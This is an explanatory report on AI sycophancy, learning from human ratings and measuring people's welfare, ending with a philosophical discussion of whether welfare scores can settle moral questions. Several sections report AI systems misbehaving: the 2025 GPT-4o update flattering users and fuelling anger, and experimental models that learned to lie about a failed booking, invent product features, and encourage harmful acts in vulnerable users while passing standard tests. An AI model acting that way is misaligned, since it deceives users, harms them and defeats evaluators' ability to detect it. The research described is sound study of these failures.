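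Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users mostly expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments that come with it. When they told the chatbot to flatter more, the convergence disappeared, but people did not move further apart than those who had no chat. Participants also found this version slightly less useful and were a little less inclined to use it again, which counts against the idea that users want ever more flattery. These findings mean that a sycophantic answer can leave someone better informed than no answer. They do not overturn the results on conflicts, because a person dividing money in an experiment has much less pride at stake than one who has fallen out with a sister.

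### How much of this comes from the ratings

Datasets of human ratings give only weak support for the idea that people like flattery and that ratings teach it to machines. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) scored how far each answer agreed with the user in three large collections of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, where paid workers played the part of users, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a lead of 10.6 points. The rest were ties. The lead was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters across five countries to capture diverse values.

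Much of that preference was also harmless, because the user was right and agreeing was correct. The collections differed most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Chatbot Arena's voters then favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So what a preference model learns about flattery depends heavily on whom the developer asks and what they are told to judge.

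Developers first train a chatbot on examples of good answers, and some sycophancy is already present before they train it on people's ratings, a stage called preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage, using three measures of sycophancy. By the end of the example stage, each model already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of the 9 comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of examples may contribute more to sycophancy than users' tastes do.

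These findings are compatible with the mathematics, in which training amplifies a habit the starting model already has, and only where the scores favour it. But they come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and companies do not publish the training stages of their large commercial systems for anyone to test. For those systems, the best evidence about ratings comes from a failure that OpenAI itself described.

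### When approval becomes the target

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

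The update made several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its tests did not catch the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. In effect, it treated users' liking for a model that agreed with them as evidence that the model was good for them.

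This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. People tend to dislike useless answers, so approval is a reasonable proxy for benefit as long as nobody is optimising for it. A system strongly optimised for approval also finds ways of earning it that are unrelated to benefit.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows that models trained on feedback from simulated users can learn harmful ways to get good ratings. One model had to book travel with a tool that returned an error. Users could not see the tool and gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users who wanted to take drugs or steal gave good ratings for encouragement, and the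 model learned to encourage them.

Williams and colleagues got a more worrying result when they made only 2 percent of the simulated users easy to exploit in this way. The model learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and encouraged them in harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. The experiment shows why an average rating is poor protection for a small group of vulnerable users, but not how often such targeting happens in practice, because the researchers simulated the users and designed their weaknesses. Real people's ratings can also miss harm. In an Anthropic analysis that The Decoder describes, users at first approved of conversations that undermined their own decision-making.

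### Asking later, writing principles, asking experts

One remedy is to ask people for ratings after they have seen how the advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a shopping chatbot. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, for example, and only the chatbot can see which models have it. They scored a purchase at −1 if it failed the customer's requirement and at 0 if the customer bought nothing. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. When they trained the chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while this score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

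The alternative is hindsight simulation, in which a language model simulates what the customer does next and how it turns out, and the evaluator gives a rating only after seeing this. The simulation can help even if it is somewhat inaccurate. Because it runs separately from the chatbot's sales talk, the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. Liang and colleagues used a language model as the evaluator during training, then tested the finished chatbots with 200 people.

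| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that customers could not tell the two chatbots apart at the time. Hindsight works well here partly because the customer stated the requirement in advance, so everybody agrees on what a good outcome is. The woman with the forgetful friend has no such requirement. Five years on, she might be content without the friend, perhaps partly because the chatbot persuaded her she was better off. A developer who uses her later view assumes that it deserves more weight than her present one. Somebody also has to choose how much later to ask her and which consequences to show her. These are bridge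 premises, and the developer would still need them after replacing the simulation with measurements of how users' lives really went.

Developers can also write down what makes a good answer and have a language model judge answers against that text. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known version. People can read and dispute the value assumptions in written principles, which is an advantage over a preference model, where nobody can point to the line that favours flattery. But principles add far more to the data than hindsight does, because the whole standard comes from whoever writes them.

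Principles also need interpreting, and kind-sounding ones can lead to flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had a language model turn them into marking schemes. A small model trained on schemes that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained on schemes that played them down. The effect was small, and values picked at random had effects in both directions. Principles also do nothing if nobody checks whether a model follows them. OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, but its launch process did not test for it. Williams and colleagues used a constitution-style prompt to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Filters of this kind often reduced the harm,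 but in the booking task, filtering led the model to stop lying about the error and start talking users out of the trip.

The GPT-4o episode supports the use of expert feedback, because testers noticed something that users' ratings had not revealed. OpenAI has since promised to let such judgements block a launch even when the numbers look good. Experts can check facts that ordinary raters cannot, and few people would object to a doctor marking down a dangerous answer about medication. But on personal questions, the choice of experts largely determines which answers count as good. A family therapist and a priest might give the woman quite different advice about forgiveness, and each could reasonably claim to know about it.

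Experts can also be wrong about how advice affects people. Conlon and Schwardmann described their experiment to 249 researchers, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked what sycophantic advice would do. About 82 percent predicted that it would push people further apart, but it brought them closer together. The researchers were forecasting an average result, not rating answers, but a rater who marks an answer down for its likely effect on the user is also making a forecast.

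### How sycophantic models are in 2026

Developers have made uneven progress on sycophancy since the GPT-4o update. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. When Conlon and Schwardmann put the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including several released in 2026, all of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This imbalance had not changed significantly since 2024.

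Longer conversations are a harder test, because users push back. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a simulated user press eight current models over five exchanges, for instance to support an unsupported accusation against a colleague. Grok 4.6 gave way or flattered in 26.2 percent of the scenarios, GPT-6 Astra in 27.4 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4 percent. These are not rates for everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues preferred scenarios that another model had already failed. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply, so a test that stops there would miss them. Tests like these usually reach the models through developers' connections. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares those connections with the apps that most people use, and suggests that the difference matters.

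A simple instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failures to 3.1 percent and Gemini's to 7.4 percent, but it also made the models colder. In scenarios testing whether models responded properly to what users had shared about their feelings or circumstances, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5 percent to 41.8 percent. A longer prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth avoided the coldness and reduced Gemini's sycophancy to 24.9 percent, although Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that prompt to their own marking scheme.

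Instructions can therefore change how sycophantic a model is, and much of the sycophancy that remains reflects a choice about how to balance candour and comfort. The marking scheme also reflects such a choice, with seven rules about sycophancy and three about warmth, and human markers who applied it agreed only moderately. Pulipaka and colleagues ask developers not to train models on their automated judge, because a model trained to score well would learn how the judge applies the ten rules and drift away from the behaviour the rules were meant to capture.

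## Learning from measurements of how people's lives go

A developer who distrusts people's ratings of advice can look at what happens to the people who receive it. The developer gives some people the advice and others something different, then finds out later how both groups are doing. This is the most direct empirical route because the data describe people's lives and not just their opinions of a chatbot.

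To learn from these measurements, a developer chooses a measure of welfare, estimates how an action affects it, works out whether the result will hold for people outside the study, and turns it into a recommendation. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how researchers there took the first two steps. They chose loneliness as their measure and randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted a person reported lower loneliness afterwards. Because the students were assigned at random, the texters are unlikely to have been more outgoing to begin with.

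The last two steps involve more guesswork. Even with this result, a system still has to judge whether texting a stranger would help a 70-year-old widower. And if it tells a student to spend the evening texting instead of revising, its advice depends on the bridge premise that being less lonely matters more than a better exam mark, which nothing in the trial supports. The choice of loneliness as the measure was also a bridge premise.

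### Four kinds of measure and the WELLBY

Measured welfare is a stand-in for welfare, based on surveys, mood reports, health records or behaviour. Most studies use one or more of these four kinds of measure.

| Measure | How researchers collect it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | People judge their life as a whole | How they feel from hour to hour |
| Momentary mood | People report their feelings now, often several times over days or weeks | Whether they think their life is going well |
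| Clinical scales | People report symptoms of depression or anxiety, and a cut-off marks likely illness | Gains among people who had no symptoms |
| Health | Questions about sleep and pain, or medical records | Healthy people whose lives are going badly |

Even life satisfaction alone is measured in several ways. On the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) describes, people rate five statements from 1 to 7, for a total between 5 and 35. Official surveys in the United Kingdom use a single question, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", with answers from 0 to 10.

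A developer who chooses health as the measure of benefit has started an objective list of what is good for people, which is one of Parfit's three types of theory about well-being. Life satisfaction does not fit neatly into any of the three, since someone can judge their life a success without having enjoyed it much.

Some economists want a single unit for comparing very different policies. The WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a 0 to 10 scale, for one year. The economist Paul Frijters and colleagues introduced it in 2020. The UK Treasury has since adopted it for judging public spending and values one WELLBY at £15,920 in 2024 prices, according to the Centre for Economic Performance at the London School of Economics.

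Suppose a town council asks an AI system which of two schemes to fund. Walking groups would raise the life satisfaction of 1,000 people by 0.2 points for a year, a gain of 200 WELLBYs. Intensive counselling would raise it by 1 point for 150 people, a gain of 150 WELLBYs. At the Treasury's value per WELLBY, the walking groups are worth about £3.2 million and the counselling about £2.4 million, so the system recommends the walking groups.

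That recommendation would change if the benefit of the walking groups faded after eight months, because their total would fall to 133, below the counselling's. It would also change if the true gain were 0.14 points instead of 0.2, a difference that few studies could detect. The calculation counts every point equally, wherever it falls on the scale and whoever gains it, an approach that the What Works Centre for Wellbeing (2020) traces to classical utilitarianism. Whether a larger total should outweigh a greater need is a question about distribution, which surveys of life satisfaction cannot settle.

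Setting a price for a WELLBY also involved choices. A background paper for the UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* recommended a range of values. The lower end is close to the value the government already placed on a year of good health, and the upper end comes from research on what people would pay for greater life satisfaction. Many studies don't include the standard question, so Parkes works out how to convert other scales to it in *Mapping Functions for Wellbeing Measures to Generate WELLBYs*. Children have had no equivalent unit, although Parkes has proposed one.

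### People follow AI advice without ending up better off

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, has tested fairly directly whether a chatbot's personal advice improves people's lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the UK population. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o. The researchers tested eight versions of this conversation, varying whether they told the model to stress safety, whether they told it to suggest concrete actions, and whether they gave it personal information about the participant. A control group talked to the same model about hobbies. In every group, a second model screened the replies and blocked any that looked harmful.

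Participants filled in ten questionnaires on mood, symptoms, sleep and well-being before the conversation, straight after it and two to three weeks later. The researchers combined the answers into one well-being score. In the last round, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, where the chatbot also made suggestions, 59.5 percent said they had followed them. People were less likely to follow advice on the problems they considered most serious, but 62 percent still did.

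Their well-being showed no matching benefit. Straight after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. By the follow-up the gap had shrunk to 0.02, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so the trial found no lasting difference. Participants did slightly better when the model had personal information about them than when it did not, but no better than people who had chatted about hobbies.

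People who followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who did not. The gap was just as large in the control group, between people who followed suggestions about their hobbies and people who did not. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion is good for people, or perhaps people who are ready to make a change both follow advice and feel better. A company that had studied only its advice users would probably have mistakenly credited the advice.

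The trial therefore gives a good reason not to treat people's willingness to follow advice as evidence that it benefits them, but it does not show that AI advice is useless. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the comparison could not detect a benefit that both kinds of conversation provided equally. Well-being in both groups had returned roughly to its starting level, which makes a large shared benefit less likely, but other events in those weeks could have hidden one. Participants had a single conversation, with a model released in May 2024 that is far weaker than those of 2026. They also self-reported whether they had followed the advice, and trying a new board game is much easier than having a difficult talk with a spouse.

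Trials of this size can also miss effects that are small for each person but large in total. If a chatbot's advice raised life satisfaction by 0.01 points, no such trial would detect it. Yet over a year, it would add 8 million WELLBYs across the 800 million people whom Luettgau and colleagues cite as users of GPT-4o. A loss of 0.01 points would be just as large and as hard to detect. Developers of popular systems constantly make decisions with effects of this kind, and measurement gives them little help.

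### Weeks of use, and weeks without

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, which is closer to how people live with these systems. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialising slightly less. The study again had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

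People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign how much time people spent, and lonely people may talk to chatbots for longer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which has the same difficulty, reports that sustained companionship with chatbots on Character.AI predicted lower well-being about a year later. Only 37 percent of the original participants returned for the second survey.

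Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, came closer to the missing comparison by taking AI away. They recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the sites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also met more people face to face. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for things, such as recipes, that they would normally have asked a chatbot for. Mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

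So these people chose every day to use a product that seems to have made them a little lonelier, and their choices and ratings of its answers would not have shown this. The effect is small, though, and participants knew which group they were in. About 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group, who stood to earn much more. The results were similar after adjusting for dropouts. Heavy daily users did not benefit more from the break than light users, so the result does not support the idea that long hours explain the loneliness in the MIT study. People who had held their accounts for longer did benefit more.

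### Where measurements go wrong

Of two sisters with equally comfortable lives, one might rate her life satisfaction 7, because she thinks nobody's life deserves a 10, and the other 9. Comparing their answers would suggest a large difference in welfare where there is none. This matters less in a randomised trial, because cautious and generous scorers end up in every group. But an intervention can change how people use the scale. An app that teaches someone to notice their anxiety may lower their reported mood even though nothing in their life has got worse. The Unjournal's *Pivotal Questions Initiative* includes a workshop for researchers and funders on which assumptions behind WELLBY comparisons matter most.

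The effect of a product can also fade as people get used to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of an open model to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with its user, for instance by joking, expressing emotions and confiding in them. About 2,000 UK adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first conversation, they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. The lift in mood after each conversation also shrank, and a month of use made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. A developer who measured mood for only one day would have chosen a relationship-seeking version.

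Adaptation to hardship raises a harder problem. Suppose someone loses their sight and, five years later, reports the same life satisfaction as before. A system that judged welfare by these reports alone would rate preventing blindness as doing little lasting good. Most people would think the system had missed something, but to explain what, they would have to rely on an idea of welfare other than the life satisfaction the survey measures.

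Some effects are delayed. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for two weeks felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the others, but only in a survey two weeks after the break ended. Of the original 625 participants, 442 answered that survey. The benefits of larger decisions can take years to appear. A man who follows advice to retrain as a nurse may be poorer, tired and less satisfied until he qualifies. If researchers measured his well-being after three months, they would count the advice as harmful, and a system trained on their results would learn to steer people away from retraining.

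Averages can hide harm to some people. If an app raises life satisfaction by 0.3 points for 90 people and lowers it by 2 points for another 10, the average still rises by 0.07. Kirk and colleagues found that 23 percent of participants grew sadder about parting from the model while liking it less, a pattern they consider an early signal of dependency. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, about one more person showed the pattern. In the trial of personal advice, about 6 to 8 percent of participants in every group, including the hobby group, developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety. The similar rates are reassuring, but the advice could still have prevented worse symptoms in some people and caused them in a similar number of others.

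Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same people. In the study by Fang and colleagues, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a review of evidence relevant to a future with less work, cites an older example, a study of unemployed people titled *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day*. A system that maximised life satisfaction would push such a person towards a job, while one that maximised daily mood might leave them alone.

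Combining the measures into one score still requires choosing how much each should count. Luettgau and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method that weights each questionnaire by how strongly its answers correlate with the others. This is a sensible way to summarise the data, but a correlation between sleep and mood does not make sleep more important to a person's welfare.

### From the people in a study to everyone else

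Results depend heavily on which chatbot people use and who they are. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app that suggests activities such as thanking a friend or going for a walk. Their trial included 486 students at three American colleges, some of whom were put on a waiting list for the app. After six weeks, the app's users reported moods about a third of a standard deviation more positive than those of students on the waiting list, and their loneliness had fallen faster. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and another holds shares in it. Students on the waiting list also knew they did not yet have the app.

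In another trial, distressed university students who used a conversational AI platform had lower anxiety after 12 weeks than those in face-to-face group therapy (ReachMD, *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial*, 2026). But *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that access to a chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a year. A system that had learned only from the students would have wrongly recommended a chatbot to the mothers.

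Even within one population, people who choose a product may respond differently from people who are given it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with a human or an AI system, then assigned them a partner at random. Participants rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had asked for the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it later, even if they had originally wanted a human. This complicates later measurements, because using the product changes some of the preferences by which people judge it.

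No developer can run a trial for every kind of person, so one alternative is to have a language model predict how satisfied people are. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, tested this on 64,000 people in 64 countries. They gave four models a description of each person, including income, health, education and country, and compared the predictions with the person's reported satisfaction. The models were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average. An ordinary statistical regression was off by 1.37, but it had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same survey.

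Even the regression's typical error is nearly seven times the 0.2-point gain from the walking groups. The models' errors also followed a pattern, so they would not cancel out across thousands of people as random errors largely would. They were largest for the people least satisfied with their lives, the ones a system most needs to notice. The models also made countries look too similar. After allowing for differences in income, health and other circumstances, average life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, while the models mostly predicted differences of less than half a point. They underestimated the dissatisfaction of people in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe, and missed the unusually high satisfaction of people in Mexico, Colombia and Peru. Some of these national differences may come from how people use the scale, so even if a model predicted the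 answers perfectly, it would still be unclear how well people's lives were going.

Most of the models also gave education more weight than the survey supported, and all of them gave too little to income and people's sense of freedom. A system that relied on them might recommend a degree to someone whose main problem was money. The survey would not be a safe guide either. People with partners report higher life satisfaction, but this may be partly because satisfied people find it easier to attract a partner.

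To find out where such errors came from, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave the models fabricated research about imaginary traits, such as hearing unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion. Three of the four models then applied the invented findings to new descriptions based on how similar the wording was. Adding real findings from neglected countries improved the predictions but did not close the gap. These were small models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better. The published version, *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, advises against using such predictions in place of people's own reports.

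A high accuracy figure can hide the same weakness. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) reports an accuracy of 93.8 percent, but only 73 percent on a score that weights each category equally, regardless of how many people are in it. If 94 people in 100 are satisfied, a program that labels everyone satisfied is right 94 percent of the time but misses every dissatisfied person.

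Some researchers score a chatbot's answers against an account of a good life instead of measuring how its users' lives go. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) introduced a benchmark with seven dimensions, including close relationships, financial stability, and faith and spirituality. None of the models tested reached the target of 90 out of 100 on all seven. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) uses an explicitly religious standard. Stating the standard so openly is useful because readers can reject it. But these scores measure only the answers, and a chatbot could give excellent advice about friendship while its users, like those in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, saw less of other people.

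### What measurement gets right

These problems don't make the measures meaningless. Fang and colleagues cite research linking chronic loneliness with a nearly 30 percent higher risk of death, a link that would be unlikely if answers to loneliness questionnaires were random. Reports of feelings can also match what people do. At the end of the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. Those who did had reported much more sadness about parting, averaging 66 on a 100-point scale, compared with 36 among those who didn't.

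Experiments are also very good at correcting mistaken beliefs about what helps. Researchers who compared texting a fellow student with texting a chatbot expected the two to work about equally well, but the student eased loneliness more, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. The trial could settle which activity helped more because everyone involved could agree in advance that less loneliness would be an improvement. Researchers can also reduce several of the errors by following people for longer, reporting who got worse as well as the average result, and including a group that uses no AI.

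Measurements are the most reliable guide to what benefits people when rival theories of welfare would all count the result as a benefit. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that in a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among participants diagnosed with depression. Someone whose depression lifts will usually enjoy life more, be in better health and have more of what they want. A developer can recommend an effective treatment for depression without deciding which of those changes made the person better off.

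## Whether measured welfare can settle what is morally better

A treatment for depression is an easy case because one person gets better by every standard and nobody else is worse off. But most public decisions help some people more than others. Suppose a town council asks an AI system which of three health policies to adopt, and researchers have solved every problem of measurement. Welfare scores run from 0 to 10, everyone agrees on them, they include every later effect, and a 6 means the same in one person's life as in another's. Could the system then work out the best policy from the scores alone?

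### Three policies with perfect scores

The town has two neighbourhoods of equal size, Hillside and Riverside. Policy A builds a large sports centre in Hillside. Policy B opens a small clinic in each neighbourhood. Policy C hands out a tonic that the council says contains a new drug. It is really coloured water, but people who believe in it sleep better, go out more and lead happier lives.

| Policy | Hillside | Riverside | Total | Worse-off neighbourhood |
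|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 5.5 | 13.5 | 5.5 |

Of the two honest policies, A has the larger total, so a classical utilitarian would choose it. Maximin, a rule associated with John Rawls, judges a policy by how its worst-off people fare, so it favours B, which gives Riverside 5 instead of 3. C beats both A and B on either rule, but it works only because the council lies. If the council has a duty not to deceive residents, it must not adopt C.

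Other rules fall between adding up the scores and maximin. If one point in Riverside counts w times as much as one point in Hillside, A is worth 9 + 3w and B is worth 6 + 5w, so B ranks higher whenever w is above 1.5. Adding up the scores sets w at 1, and maximin amounts to making w very large. Both extremes have awkward results. Adding up ranks a town that scores (10, 0) above one that scores (5, 4.9). Maximin ranks (3.2, 3.1) above (9, 3), even though Hillside loses almost six points and Riverside gains only a tenth of a point.

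More welfare data would not reveal the right value of w, because a larger survey would produce the same scores. Riverside's residents might resent a sports centre they rarely use, but perfect scores already reflect that resentment. The council could ask people which rule they favour, and many would think it should. That would give it evidence about opinion, but it would still need a further premise about how much opinion should count.

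### Hume and Moore on the missing premise

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume complained that writers on morality begin with observations about God or human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then suddenly switch to "ought". He asked them to justify the switch, since it was hard to see how an "ought" could follow from an "is". The council would make the same leap if it argued that it ought to adopt C because C has the highest total. The argument also needs the premise that the council ought to adopt whatever has the highest total. Anyone who thinks the lie is wrong will reject that premise without disputing any of the scores.

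Just before that passage, Hume made the bolder claim that wrongness depends on how observers feel. He asked readers to examine a wilful murder from every side and look for the fact that they call vice. He said they would find only passions, motives, decisions and thoughts, until they looked into themselves and found disapproval. A complete record of policy C would likewise contain what the council said, what residents believed and how they fared, with no separate entry for wrongness. But one can accept Hume's point about the missing premise without accepting the bolder one.

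In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) rely on the philosopher Daniel Singer's modest version of the gap, which holds that no valid argument leads from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion. Philosophers dispute how robust even this version is. If it holds, it limits what anyone can deduce from welfare scores, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's result limits what a system can infer from choices without normative assumptions. It does not settle whether there are moral facts, or imply that all bridge premises are equally good.

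If "better" meant "higher in total welfare", the gap would close, because A would be better than B by definition. In 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore gave what became the standard objection to such definitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, "it is pleasant, but is it good?" is an open question. Someone can understand both words and still wonder about the answer, whereas nobody who understands the word "bachelor" can wonder whether a bachelor is married. Moore also applied the test to a definition of the good as whatever we desire to desire. It still makes sense to ask whether it is good to desire to desire something.

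A Riverside resident can ask "I see that A has the higher total, but is it better?" without misunderstanding the word "better". Moore also noticed that such definitions defeat their own purpose. If "good" only meant "pleasant", then saying that pleasure is good would only be saying that pleasure is pleasant, which gives nobody a reason to pursue it.

According to the Encyclopedia, some views in metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true) still build on the argument, while other philosophers dismiss it as a crude fallacy. The argument is fairly good evidence that "good" and "pleasant" differ in meaning. But words with different meanings can refer to the same thing, and naturalists rely heavily on this point.

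### What a perfect score might leave out

The scores in the example are perfect only by assumption. To produce such scores, someone would first have to decide what counts towards welfare, and that decision affects policy C most.

Nozick's imaginary experience machine is usually used as an argument against hedonism. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) gave several reasons why people might refuse to plug in, including that they want to do things as well as experience doing them, and that they want to be a certain sort of person. A passage he added in 1989 is closer to the case of the council's tonic. It describes a person whose great satisfaction rests entirely on deceptions they never detect. Critics only pretend to admire this person's art, their apparently faithful partner has secret affairs, and their apparently loving children hate them. Few of us would want our own children to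 live such a life, however happy it felt.

If Nozick is right and the scores record only how life feels, C's 8 and 5.5 are too high. Researchers could correct them by subtracting something for the harm of being fooled. If C still came out ahead, Nozick's example would give no further reason to reject it, but many people would still object that the council has no right to lie to residents, however much they benefit. Adjusting the scores can't answer that objection, because it is about how the council treats people, not how their lives go.

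The evidence that people reject the experience machine is weaker than philosophers long assumed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84 percent of participants refused to plug in in one study and 71 percent in another. Deducing that contact with reality is good for people because most of them value it would also jump from "is" to "ought". The better argument is that the value of reality best explains why so many people care about it.

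However, De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, attributed the refusals to status quo bias, a preference for the situation one is already in. When he asked people to imagine already living in a simulation, many chose to stay. The philosopher Dan Weijers, who ran the study with the 84 percent figure, found that about a third of those who refused had ignored part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. He then removed irrelevant details, asked people to choose for a stranger, and made neither life the familiar one. Together these changes cut the share choosing reality by 40 percentage points. A substantial share still chose reality, but hedonists can reasonably deny that the thought experiment refutes them.

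People who have learned to expect little raise a different problem. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of someone who is hungry, homeless and ill but has learned to want only what seems realistic and to "take pleasure in small mercies" (quoted in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*). Such a person may report being quite happy. Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She seems to have thought that abuse was painful and bad, but that women had to put up with it. She did not see it as a violation of her rights. She later left, and now spends much of her time helping other battered women report their cases to the police.

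Vasanti's years in the marriage were poor evidence of what was good for her, and people with the fewest options are the most likely to leave such misleading evidence. If Riverside's residents score 5 under policy B partly because they expect so little, the score is too high. But correcting it requires some account of what they are entitled to expect.

A defender of desire theories can reply that Vasanti's later wishes count because they were better informed. This reply works well in her case, since she had learned that she had rights, but it does not cover every change. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that people's preferences also drift, or adapt to oppressive and addictive surroundings, without becoming better informed. A system that serves someone for years must distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, and Zhi-Xuan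 and colleagues see no obvious way to do so.

Critics on the other side think talk of adapted preferences is dangerous. *Amartya Sen as paternalist*, published by the IEA, a free-market think tank in London, defends the traditional liberal view that people's choices are a reasonable guide to what they value, and warns that Sen's position leads towards paternalism. An official or a machine could indeed dismiss almost any unwelcome choice as adapted. However, judging that a preference is adapted is different from overriding it. Someone can think Vasanti deserved far better than she expected and still think nobody else should have decided when she would leave.

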